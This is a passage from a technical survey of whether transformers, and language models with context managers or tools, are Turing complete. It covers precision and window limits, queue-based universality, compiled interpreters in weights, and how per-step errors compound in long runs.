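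Cui and colleagues compare scaling families to circuits. John Savage proved in 1972 that if a Turing machine decides a language in time T(n), then for every input length n there is a circuit of size at most proportional to T(n)² that decides the language on inputs of that length. Each circuit handles only one input length, so the existence of larger circuits for longer inputs does not make any of them universal. Cui and colleagues argue that a theorem about ever larger windows likewise gives a useful bound on resources but does not establish Turing completeness. They place the 2019 proof in the scaling group both because the transformer's window must hold n + t tokens after t steps and because its precision is unbounded.

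### Whether the 2019 transformer changes with its input

The comparison with circuits suits some constructions well. Li, Liu and colleagues write a different circuit into the positional encoding for each input length, and Brösamle and Eckstein add layers for longer runs. In both cases a longer input can require different weights.

The weights in Pérez and colleagues' construction, by contrast, depend only on the Turing machine, and one formula gives the positional encoding of every position. A circuit family can contain an unrelated circuit for each input length. The 2019 framework rules this out by requiring the positional encoding to be computable.

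The sequence grows in the 2019 construction, as the tape does in a Turing machine. A Turing machine with more tape still counts as the same machine, because the tape is separate from the control, the finite table that determines each step. The fixed systems in *Position* rely on the same separation, since their context managers may store strings of any length outside the window. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept unlimited storage, but they disagree about whether a single pass of the model may read all of it.

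The fact that real hardware is finite does not help the critics either. A laptop has a finite number of states, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton, but a Turing machine describes it better because the laptop's programs need not change when someone adds memory. The same holds for a transformer whose window is limited only by the available memory, but not for a model such as BERT, which learns a separate vector for each position and has none for positions beyond a fixed maximum.

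The objection is strongest on precision. A Turing machine's control stays the same however long the tape gets, but the numbers inside the 2019 transformer need about five more bits each time the run doubles in length. Even a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer will ever take, would need only several hundred bits per number. But no fixed number format is enough for every run, so the part of the transformer that corresponds to the control has to grow with the tape. Unlimited precision also allows constructions like the 2020 proof, which encodes the entire tape in the digits of a number.

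A deployed system with a fixed window cannot run the 2019 construction for long, because the construction needs every earlier output. What the system can compute depends on what happens to the tokens that no longer fit.

### Summaries of fixed length

A transformer with a fixed window of N tokens and fixed precision is a finite table that assigns a next token to every possible window. If the context manager could run Python programs, the system would be Turing complete with any model. Cui and colleagues therefore consider only simple managers, which keep tokens in structures such as queues and can do little more than remove, shift and append a fixed number of tokens at a time.

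The simplest context manager discards the oldest token when the window is full. The window then has only finitely many possible contents, so the system is a finite automaton.

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI can instead replace older parts of a conversation with a summary. In the formal version, when the window is nearly full, the manager puts a summarisation instruction before the first N − 1 tokens. The model outputs a summary, which in the simplest case is a single token. The summary replaces those tokens, and the manager fills the freed space with the next part of the input.

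A Turing machine can simulate this system with a constant amount of working memory. It needs to read the input only once, from left to right, because the system cannot access tokens it has already summarised. The working tape holds at most N tokens plus the space needed for one pass of the model, and neither amount depends on the input. Machines with constant working memory recognise exactly the regular languages, so the system can recognise only regular languages. With a suitable model, it can recognise any given regular language, because a summary token can record the state of a finite automaton.

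A system with one fixed model and a limited context window cannot even check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and the window holds 50, which allows about 10¹⁰⁰ different contents. There are about 10¹²⁰ strings of 400 bits, so the window must have the same contents after the system reads some string x as after it reads some different string y. If the rest of the input is a separator followed by x, the system gives the same answer whether the first string was x or y, although the correct answers differ. By the same argument, the system cannot recognize palindromes or check the addition of long binary numbers.

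For practical window sizes, the automaton can be enormous, since its number of states can grow exponentially with the window. A window of 100,000 tokens could hold both halves of most texts anyone would want to compare. The limit also holds only if summaries have a fixed length. The summarised chains of thought in Brösamle and Eckstein's proof avoid the limit because their summaries grow with the space the machine uses.

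### A queue outside the window

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, use a manager that never discards information on its own. The model reads the first N tokens of the sequence. The manager then appends the model's output to the end of the sequence, which may be far outside the window, and deletes the first token. The window covers only the front of the sequence, whereas in the queue construction of *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* it covers the entire queue.

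Schuurmans and colleagues concede that this may seem a peculiar way to use a language model, because the model is trained to predict the token directly after its window. The procedure matches the *Lag system*, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system is a list of rules. Each rule maps the first N symbols of a string to the symbols to append, and the system then deletes the first symbol. Any deterministic language model with a window of N tokens defines such a list, with one rule for each possible window.

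If the model appends exactly one token per step, the sequence stays the same length as the input. A Turing machine can store it in as many cells as the input has tokens, and needs only a constant amount of extra space to run the model. The system is therefore no more powerful than a machine with linear space.

It is also no weaker, even with a window of two tokens. Let each token represent one tape cell, and let the token for the head's cell also contain the machine's state. The queue turns in only one direction but the head can move in both, so the model makes two trips round the queue for each machine step. On the first trip, it replaces each token with a pair made up of the cell and its right-hand neighbour. On the second, the window contains two overlapping pairs and so covers three neighbouring cells. These three determine the new content of the middle cell, because the head can reach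 it only from an adjacent cell.

The table shows one step of the machine that accepts strings ending in b. The machine has just read the input ab and is on the blank in cell 3, in the state *read*. It next moves left and enters the state *back*.

| | Queue, front first |
|---|---|
| Start | blank₀, a₁, b₂, blank₃ with *read* |
| After the first trip | (blank₀, a₁), (a₁, b₂), (b₂, blank₃ with *read*), (blank₃ with *read*, blank₀) |
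| After the second trip | a₁, b₂ with *back*, blank₃, blank₀ |

The last lookup of the second trip needs the old content of cell 1, which the model has already updated, so each new token also stores the cell's old content. The order of the cells has shifted by one place, which makes no difference on a ring. If a machine uses three cells per input symbol, each token can store three cells, and the same works for any other constant.

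The transformer's part is to compute a function of two tokens, and Cui and colleagues prove that one layer with softmax attention can compute any such function. If the two tokens differ, one attention head gives the first a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and another head reverses these weights. Both outputs are mixtures, but with known proportions. With e ≈ 2.718, the first token's vector is therefore

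(e · output of head 1 − output of head 2) / (e − 1),

and swapping the two outputs gives the second token's vector. The feed-forward network then looks up the pair in a table. Softmax causes no trouble here because the window never has more than two positions, so the unwanted weight cannot build up.

One token per step thus gives exactly linear space. This is enough for comparing strings, recognising palindromes and checking sums, but some computable problems provably need more space.

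If the model can sometimes append two tokens, the queue can grow by a cell whenever the machine needs more tape. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that such a system is Turing complete, again with a window of two. They let the model generate tokens until it produces a special stop token, which the manager discards. Cui and colleagues describe an alternative in which the model generates only one token per call. The manager gives the model the same two tokens twice, each time with a marker for which output to produce, appends both outputs, and then deletes one token from the front.

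A manager with an external memory can store each tape cell under its number and give the model only the machine's state and the symbol under the head, so it does not need a queue.

| What the manager does with tokens outside the window | Computing power |
|---|---|
| Discards them | finite automata |
| Replaces them with a summary of fixed length | finite automata |
| Keeps them in a queue, one new token per step | Turing machines with linear space |
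| Keeps them in a queue, up to two new tokens per step | all Turing machines |
| Writes them to and reads them from external memory | all Turing machines |

In each of these systems the transformer only has to reproduce a finite table, which many simpler programs could also do. This supports the claim in *Position* that context management affects the power of a fixed system more than the transformer does. It also means these results reveal little about transformers in particular.

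### Tests on two language models

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested whether a trained model can reproduce such a table reliably, using Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing its weights. The table came from U₁₅,₂, one of the smallest known universal Turing machines, which has 15 states and two tape symbols and was published by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods in 2009. Since a universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine, a model that handles these few table entries correctly can in principle compute anything computable.

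The model works like a processor connected to a dictionary, which stores the tape, the head's position and a prompt for each of the 15 states. In each cycle, a short program fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol under the head and sends the result to the model. The program then searches the reply for assignments and carries them out.

Each prompt begins with the same worked examples of assignments and if-statements. The prompt for state A then sets the result to a compact code for "write 0, move right, go to B", and an if-statement changes it to the code for "write 1, move right, stay in A" if the symbol is 1. The model has to evaluate the condition and output the correct result. The head's position stays in the dictionary and never enters the prompt, so neither the window nor the precision has to grow when the head moves far along the tape.

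In one state, the machine does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans checked that the model answers all of them correctly. By induction, the system then simulates the machine for any number of steps. Schuurmans limited the surrounding program's text processing to operations that a finite automaton can perform, to ensure that the universality did not come from that program.

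Schuurmans and colleagues later considered even this too much outside help, because the program that parses the replies does part of the computation. Their 2024 version therefore uses only the queue. They translated U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system with 2,027 rules over 262 symbols and wrote a single system prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given this prompt and the two symbols at the front of the queue, the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly when it always chose the most probable token. Only about 3 percent of the 68,644 possible symbol pairs have a rule.

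Something outside the model still has to store the queue and give the model the right two symbols, but it no longer interprets what the model writes. Schuurmans and colleagues conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with this prompt and decoding method, is a general-purpose computer.

Cui and colleagues object that the 2023 paper offers experimental evidence but no construction explaining how a transformer carries out the steps. But checking every entry in a finite table is as good as a proof, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Long runs depend heavily on this condition. If a model made one random error per million steps, a run of a million steps would have a 37 percent chance of being correct. A universal machine may need far more steps than that to run a simple program.

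### Fixed precision with an unlimited window

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, study the opposite case, a single fixed model with an unlimited context window. Their transformers use softmax attention and rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which represents the distance between two tokens by sines and cosines. Many current language models use RoPE.

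Their first theorem is that no model that keeps q decimal places can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with intermediate tokens. The theorem covers any task in which repeating part of the input keeps changing the answer, such as computing the sum 1 + 1 + ... + 1, where each additional "+1" gives a new result.

Because of rounding, the sines and cosines repeat exactly after some number of positions, C. The proof compares a very long sum with a second one that has C more copies of "+1". Every additional token then has more than 10²ᑫ counterparts earlier in the input with the same vector and the same positional code, as seen from the end of the sequence. In each attention head, there are two possibilities:

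- The exponentials of the additional tokens' scores round to zero, so these tokens have no influence.
- They don't round to zero, in which case each is at least 10⁻ᑫ. The counterparts have the same values, so in both inputs the total exceeds 10ᑫ, the largest number the format allows. The model treats the total as infinite, and every weight in the head becomes zero.

Attention therefore returns the same result for both sums. By induction, this holds in every layer and then for every generated token, so the model writes the same text and gives the same answer to both.

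The proof also applies to yes-or-no questions, which the theorem does not cover. On inputs that consist only of a's, the model's answers must eventually repeat with period C as the input gets longer, so it cannot recognise the strings whose length is a power of two.

This limit appears only at extreme lengths. With seven decimal places, roughly the precision of a 32-bit number, the argument requires more than 10¹⁴ repetitions. The second possibility also depends on the rule that an overflowing total sets all weights to zero. The result is compatible with Li and Wang's fixed-precision simulation, because their model uses hard attention and a code that marks the oldest token in a sliding window. In Qiao and colleagues' setting, no token ever leaves the window.

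### How much one token can matter

With unlimited precision, Qiao and colleagues measure how far the model's output can change if one input token changes. The output here means the scores for the possible next tokens, and the changed token can be any except the last. For a model with L layers and a sequence of n tokens, the change is at most

C · (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n,

where C is now a constant that depends only on the model.

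The bound follows from how softmax distributes attention weight. The vocabulary is finite and the positional codes are bounded, so all attention scores lie between −S and S for some fixed S, and no position can receive more than e²ˢ/n of the weight. After the first layer, changing one token therefore has an effect of order 1/j at each later position j. The second layer adds up these effects. Their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows like ln n, and dividing by n again gives (ln n)/n. Each further layer adds another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also construct a model that reaches the bound up to a constant factor by averaging over all positions in every layer.

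Ignoring the constant, the bound for three layers is 0.048 at a thousand tokens and 0.0002 at a million, so even the second-to-last token eventually has almost no influence. But for 32 layers, the bound is about 10²⁹ at a million tokens, which is no restriction, and it falls below 1 only at around 10⁶⁸ tokens. No real input could be that long, so deep models never reach the limit the theorem describes.

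Qiao and colleagues need further conditions to turn this bound into a result about Turing completeness. One theorem requires the model to be confident, meaning that the score of the chosen token must exceed all others by a fixed margin. For example, the last operation on a long nested expression made of zeros might either add 1 or multiply by 1. The correct answers are then 1 and 0, but the two inputs differ in a single token. At some point the model has to write different tokens for the two inputs, but its scores are almost the same, so for long enough expressions it cannot choose both tokens with the required margin. The same applies to every task that has infinitely many inputs where changing relatively few tokens changes the answer.

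A second theorem drops the margin and applies to trained models instead. It assumes that training involves some randomness and gives the weights a continuous probability distribution, so any exact combination of weights has probability zero. It also assumes that only a limited number of chains of thought count as correct for each input. Under these assumptions, the probability that the trained model solves the task at every length is zero.

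The proof varies only the biases, the constants that the model adds to the scores of the possible next tokens. The model can write different tokens for the two nearly identical expressions only if the difference between two biases lies in a certain interval. This interval shrinks towards a single point as the expressions get longer, and a random number has zero probability of equaling that point.

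Such weights may exist even though they have probability zero, since any weights constructed by hand also have probability zero under a continuous distribution. The theorem requires perfect answers at all lengths and sets no limit on how long a trained model can remain correct. Qiao and colleagues point out that it also does not carry over to fixed precision, because a model then has only finitely many possible settings, and each can have a positive probability. They leave open whether their type of transformer is Turing complete with unlimited precision and no further conditions.

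### Why hard attention escapes the bound

Hard attention violates the assumption behind the bound. In the 2019 construction, the decoder gives all its weight to the step of the last visit, however long the history is. A different symbol at that step would completely change the decoder's output. The construction also uses the position number i itself, so its vector entries are also unbounded.

The softmax proof by Jiang and colleagues avoids the bound in another way. Its attention only counts, and changing one token may shift a share by no more than 1/n, which is consistent with the bound. But its feed-forward networks contain units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and these can turn a tiny difference into a difference of 1. The networks that Qiao and colleagues consider can magnify a difference only by a fixed factor.

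Qiao and colleagues describe earlier work less accurately. They say that a group of earlier results, including the one by Pérez and colleagues, construct a separate transformer for each limit on the input length. This is true of Brösamle and Eckstein's proof. But the 2019 transformer has the same weights for all lengths, so the description fits it only if changing the number format counts as changing the transformer.

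### Agents with a memory

Qiao and colleagues also prove that a fixed-precision transformer becomes Turing complete as part of an *agent*, a loop that calls models and simple tools. The memory contains the Turing machine's tape, with the current state written next to the head's cell between two markers. In each cycle, a decision model checks whether the machine has halted. If not, a search tool cuts out the few symbols around the head, an execution model rewrites them according to the transition table, and a replacement tool puts the result back.

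The tools are the same for every Turing machine and run in linear time. Both models have a constant number of layers, and their precision grows only with the logarithm of the machine's number of states, so it does not depend on the input. A single transformer can do both jobs if an extra symbol indicates which to do next. The construction divides the work much as Schuurmans does, but it is supported by a proof rather than by tests on a particular model.

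However, the agent does not quite fit the definition of a fixed system. The execution model reads only a short excerpt of the memory, but the decision model reads all of it in every cycle, so its window has to grow with the tape. It reads the whole memory only to look for a few special symbols, which a tool could presumably do instead.

Qiao and colleagues compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model had to solve each expression in one response. The agent used the same language model, but one call selected the next operation, a second call computed it, and a tool wrote the result back into the expression. At 30 operators, the agent was more accurate by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air.

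The errors of GLM4.5-air over the whole test show where the gain came from.

| | Single model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of operations or wrong arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
| Invalid format or cut-off output | 11 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |

For short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better or even worse, because each additional call is another chance to make a mistake.

Some of the agent's advantage may come from its larger token budget. The single model could generate at most 1,024 tokens, while the agent could generate up to 512 per call and needed about 60 calls for 30 operators, for a limit of roughly 30,000. The experiment shows that breaking a calculation into small steps helped these models, but it does not test the limits that the theorems on precision and sensitivity describe. An expression with 30 operators is far too short for those theorems to matter, and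 it fits easily into any of these models' context windows.

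## Transformers trained or built to execute programs

The 2019 theorem proves only that there are weights with which a transformer can run programs. For a transformer to run them dependably, training or some other procedure also has to produce such weights, and the finished model has to carry out long computations without error.

### Learning from answers and from traces

In 2021, Nye and colleagues tested whether transformers learn to compute better when they write intermediate results in a scratchpad. The tasks included addition and evaluating polynomials of degree three or less. For addition, they trained models of various sizes on numbers of up to eight digits. The larger models learned the task with a scratchpad and could also add some numbers of nine and ten digits. Models of every size failed on these longer numbers without a scratchpad.

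| Method | Correct without a scratchpad | Correct with a scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| A few examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Further training on the task | 31.8% | 50.7% |

They also taught models to execute short Python programs by writing out a trace of the variables' values after each line, which again worked better than predicting the output directly. The scores are low by current standards, but the comparison showed that the same model could learn more from traces than from answers alone.

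Colin Wei, Yining Chen and Tengyu Ma studied learning theoretically in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (2021). They objected that an existence proof may use weights that a learner could not identify from any realistic amount of data, such as weights that depend on the far digits of a number. They therefore required that a learner that fits a limited number of examples must end up with a network that is also accurate on new inputs from the same source.

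Wei, Chen and Ma prove that transformers can approximate Turing machines in a way that can be learned from a limited number of examples. For machines that run for at most T steps, the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of symbols and the logarithm of T. Raising T from a thousand to a million only doubles the logarithm. The proof builds a transformer that corrects small errors in its intermediate values, because networks that tolerate such errors need fewer examples.

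The examples contain only inputs and final answers, and the theorem assumes that the learner finds the weights that fit them best. Finding those weights may be infeasible in practice. Most cryptographers believe that some functions are quick to compute with a secret key but have outputs that look random to anyone without it. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can learn every quickly computable function from inputs and answers alone.

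Eran Malach avoids this obstacle in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) by assuming that the training data contain the full trace of each computation. Learning then splits into many small problems, one for each token. Malach proves that even linear predictors, which only add up weighted inputs and pick the token with the highest total, can learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently.

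For example, no linear predictor can tell from two bits x and y alone whether exactly one of them is 1. But if the trace first records z, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, the answer is x + y − 2z. A linear predictor can compute z by checking whether x + y is at least 2. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a function needs its *length complexity*.

The theorem requires correct traces in a suitable format, and for many tasks, supplying them means already knowing the algorithm. Each prediction must also be very accurate. An error rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per token is enough to keep the risk of any error in a thousand tokens below 1 percent. Since linear predictors suffice, the result depends more on the training data than on the transformer.

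Neither theorem implies that a model trained on short inputs will handle longer ones. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024). In a *Turing program*, the model writes out the whole tape at every step, copying the previous version with a small change near the head. Unlike the 2019 decoder, it doesn't have to search for the last visit to a cell, but a run of t steps on s cells takes on the order of t · s tokens.

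Hou and colleagues trained transformers on additions of up to 50 digits, and the models got 98 percent of 100-digit additions right. Models trained on multiplication or on randomly generated Turing machines also handled inputs longer than those in training. These results depended on a positional encoding that restricts some attention heads to the most recent tokens. Hou and colleagues also prove that a transformer can execute any Turing program, provided that no stretch of a certain length occurs twice on the tape. Their construction needs this condition because the model locates its position while copying by matching the last few tokens. The experiments used ordinary training rather than the idealised learner in the length guarantee of Jiang and colleagues, but they tested inputs only about twice as long as those in training.

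### A program in the prompt

Most simulation theorems provide a different transformer for each Turing machine, but people use one language model for many tasks and change only the prompt. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues construct a single decoder-only transformer that can compute every computable function when given a prompt that describes the function. The input follows the prompt, and the same prompt works for all inputs of any length.

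A prompt cannot list a Turing machine's table with one token per state, because the vocabulary is fixed and machines can have any number of states. Qiu and colleagues therefore use programs for a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold only 0s and 1s. An instruction can move a head, write a bit, halt, or jump to another line depending on the bit under a head. The following program finds the first 1 on tape A.

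| Line | Instruction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A?3 | If the cell is 1, go to line 3 |
| 1 | AR | Move right |
| 2 | A!1 | If the cell is 0, go to line 1 |
| 3 | # | Halt |

The transformer first generates tokens that write the input onto tape A. It then records the machine's run in intermediate tokens and reconstructs the machine's current state from them. On the input 001, for example, the machine executes lines 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3.

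If a two-tape Turing machine computes a function in t steps, the transformer needs on the order of t tokens, or t log t for machines with more tapes. Earlier proofs already implied that a universal transformer exists, since they apply to a universal Turing machine. The new construction makes it possible to write the program as a plain list of instructions without losing much speed.

The construction uses hard attention and log precision, so *Position* would count it as a scaling family rather than a fixed system. Its weights are also designed to contain an interpreter. A trained language model can follow arbitrary programs in its prompt only to the extent that training has produced something similar.

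### An interpreter in the weights

On 11 March 2026, the company Percepta announced a working system of this kind, which its *Field Notes* (2026) describe as a computer inside a transformer that executes arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which compilers can translate C. Percepta generated these weights with a compiler instead of training them.

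To add 3 and 5, the program puts both numbers on a stack, replaces them with their sum and outputs the result. For each instruction, the model writes the result and the change in the stack's height, which here is +1, +1 and −1. No instruction takes more than five tokens. The model computes the current height by averaging these changes and multiplying by the number of tokens, much as the 2019 decoder tracks the head's position.

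To read memory, the model has to find the value stored at a given address. Address j has the key (2j, −j²), and the model uses the query (i, 1) to look up address i. Their dot product, 2ij − j², is largest when j = i. This is the parabola score from the lecture slides by Chiang and colleagues. For i = 5, the scores are as follows:

| Address | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
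| Score | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 |

An ordinary decoder would compute all these scores. But the scores rise up to the right address and fall after it, so a search can compare two neighbours in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the maximum, and repeat. For a million addresses, this takes about 20 comparisons.

The method works for any keys made of two numbers, which can be drawn as points in a plane. The highest-scoring key always lies on the *convex hull*, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Along the hull, scores again rise to the maximum and then fall. The software updates the hull as the model generates tokens. Over a million tokens, one attention head needs roughly 20 million comparisons instead of 500 billion.

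This speed depends on hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring key, whereas softmax uses every score. Tzamos suggests approximating softmax with the few highest-scoring keys. Precision also limits the address range. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, so the scores are guaranteed to be exact only for addresses up to about 2,900. With 64-bit numbers, the address limit rises to about 67 million.

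The model has seven layers, 18 attention heads per layer, and vectors with 36 entries. According to Tzamos, it generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. It ran a compiled Sudoku solver and completed a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes, enough time to generate about five million tokens at that speed.

Percepta published its article without code or weights. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, reports an outside test in which a software architect and an AI system rebuilt the design from its description. Their version has 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters. On every test program, including one for Fibonacci numbers, its trace exactly matched a conventional interpreter's. With 50,000 stored entries, the fast lookup was 35 times as fast as a full scan. A later version of the code, *llm as computer*, has 55 instructions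 and ran 1.2 million steps in 0.56 seconds in Python. These tests support the design, but they do not check Percepta's speed figures or its Sudoku results.

The team behind the rebuild also tried to train a transformer to do the same job. It learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but had trouble adding them, and its best result was 39 perfect traces out of 50. When the team went back to compiled weights, addition worked immediately. The architecture could therefore represent the interpreter, and the difficulty lay in training, at least with the methods they tried.

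The purpose of such an interpreter is less clear, since a language model can call a conventional one that runs faster. According to austegard.com, one possible use is in training, because a computation inside the network could pass error signals back to the rest of the model. But hard attention returns the same entry after any small change to the query, so these signals would not indicate which address the model should have read.

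### How errors add up

A compiled interpreter repeats exact operations, whereas a trained model has some chance of error at every step. If each step fails with a probability of 0.1 percent, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a given level s. If each step has accuracy p, the length is ln s / ln p steps.

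| Error per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, lets a transformer run ten times as many steps on average before it makes an error.

Real errors are not independent, however. Sinha and colleagues gave models a word in each turn, to be looked up in a list and its value added to a running total, and then inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less susceptible. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had been trained to write a chain of thought before each answer.

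Agents show a similar pattern. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in runs of 20 to 200 steps, an error at one step makes an error at the next roughly 11 to 14 times as likely. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that mean accuracy per step in another set of long runs fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, find that independent errors also fit poorly for repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and list reversal. They suspect that attention picks up a little noise from irrelevant tokens and that the model writes a wrong token once the total noise passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r for the noise and q for the number of ways to go wrong. If q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

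1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this with independent errors, with both curves set to 50 percent at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Noise formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, which can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. The formula fitted most results from eight tasks, three models and 200,000 prompts. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, but it did once the prompt prescribed a method. A good fit does not prove that noise in attention is the cause, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful baseline and finds that real runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

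### Language models as Turing machines

Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, tested four language models on 116 random Turing machines that halt after 8 to 128 steps. The prompt explained how to carry out a step, and the model wrote the new tape after each step. A program checked every tape and ended the run at the first error.

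The share of runs without an error dropped sharply after about 20 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but from step 60 onwards fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct. Lima and colleagues describe this as predicting a correct transition only about 25 percent of the time, which understates the model's per-step accuracy. If errors were independent and 25 percent of runs were still correct after 60 steps, the model would be getting about 97.7 percent of individual steps right.

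Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 completed any runs of 128 steps, and only when they could see the whole history. Models that received just the current tape generally did worse. This can be consistent with the finding that models repeat their own mistakes, because each run ended at its first error, so the history contained only correct steps, which could serve as worked examples.

Results vary widely with the task. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single response with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. For GPT-5, that is about one error in 10,000 steps. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could not do more than six. Adding numbers is easier than simulating a Turing machine because a model can add them in any order and combine them in groups.

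Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open-weight models lists of arithmetic instructions. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent on 5-step lists to 20 percent on 95-step lists. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest result. Many responses skipped steps or gave no answer, so wrong arithmetic was only part of the problem. The average includes models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters and no closed commercial models, so it is a poor guide to what the best models can do.

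### Voting, lookahead and tools

Error correction can greatly extend runs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the solution strategy and the current position and produced one move. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted.

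If a single answer is correct with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the correct one wins by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting reduces the error per step from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. This raises the chance of completing all the moves from practically zero to about 99.9 percent. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

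The calculation assumes that the model is usually right at every step and that its errors differ from one sample to the next. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show that the first assumption can fail. In Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, most moves were easy, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at a few positions. Voting lowers accuracy at such positions. If p is 0.4, the correct answer wins by three votes only 23 percent of the time.

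Their method, LEAD, has the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers differ, then combines plans that start from neighbouring positions. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, so planning ahead can expose the error. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76 percent of puzzles that take 195 moves, while voting on single moves failed on puzzles longer than 143 moves. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if all the initial answers agree on it.

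*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested remembering intermediate results separately from doing the arithmetic. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the calculations, and the model had to pass four numbers correctly from each call to the next. With one provider, the checksum was correct in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one. Another 71 runs produced none, including some that the researchers had aborted during development.

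Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Runs usually failed early when the software removed that reasoning or moved it to another part of the conversation. Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with more copies of the model that voted on each calculation. Some runs still produced the right checksum, and most of the remaining failures came from passing on a wrong number.

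A model that is allowed to write and run code can avoid most of these difficulties. Pushkin and Abbé cite a finding that models which fail to list all the moves of a puzzle can write a Python function that generates them. A conventional interpreter then does the long computation, and the model only has to write a short, correct program.
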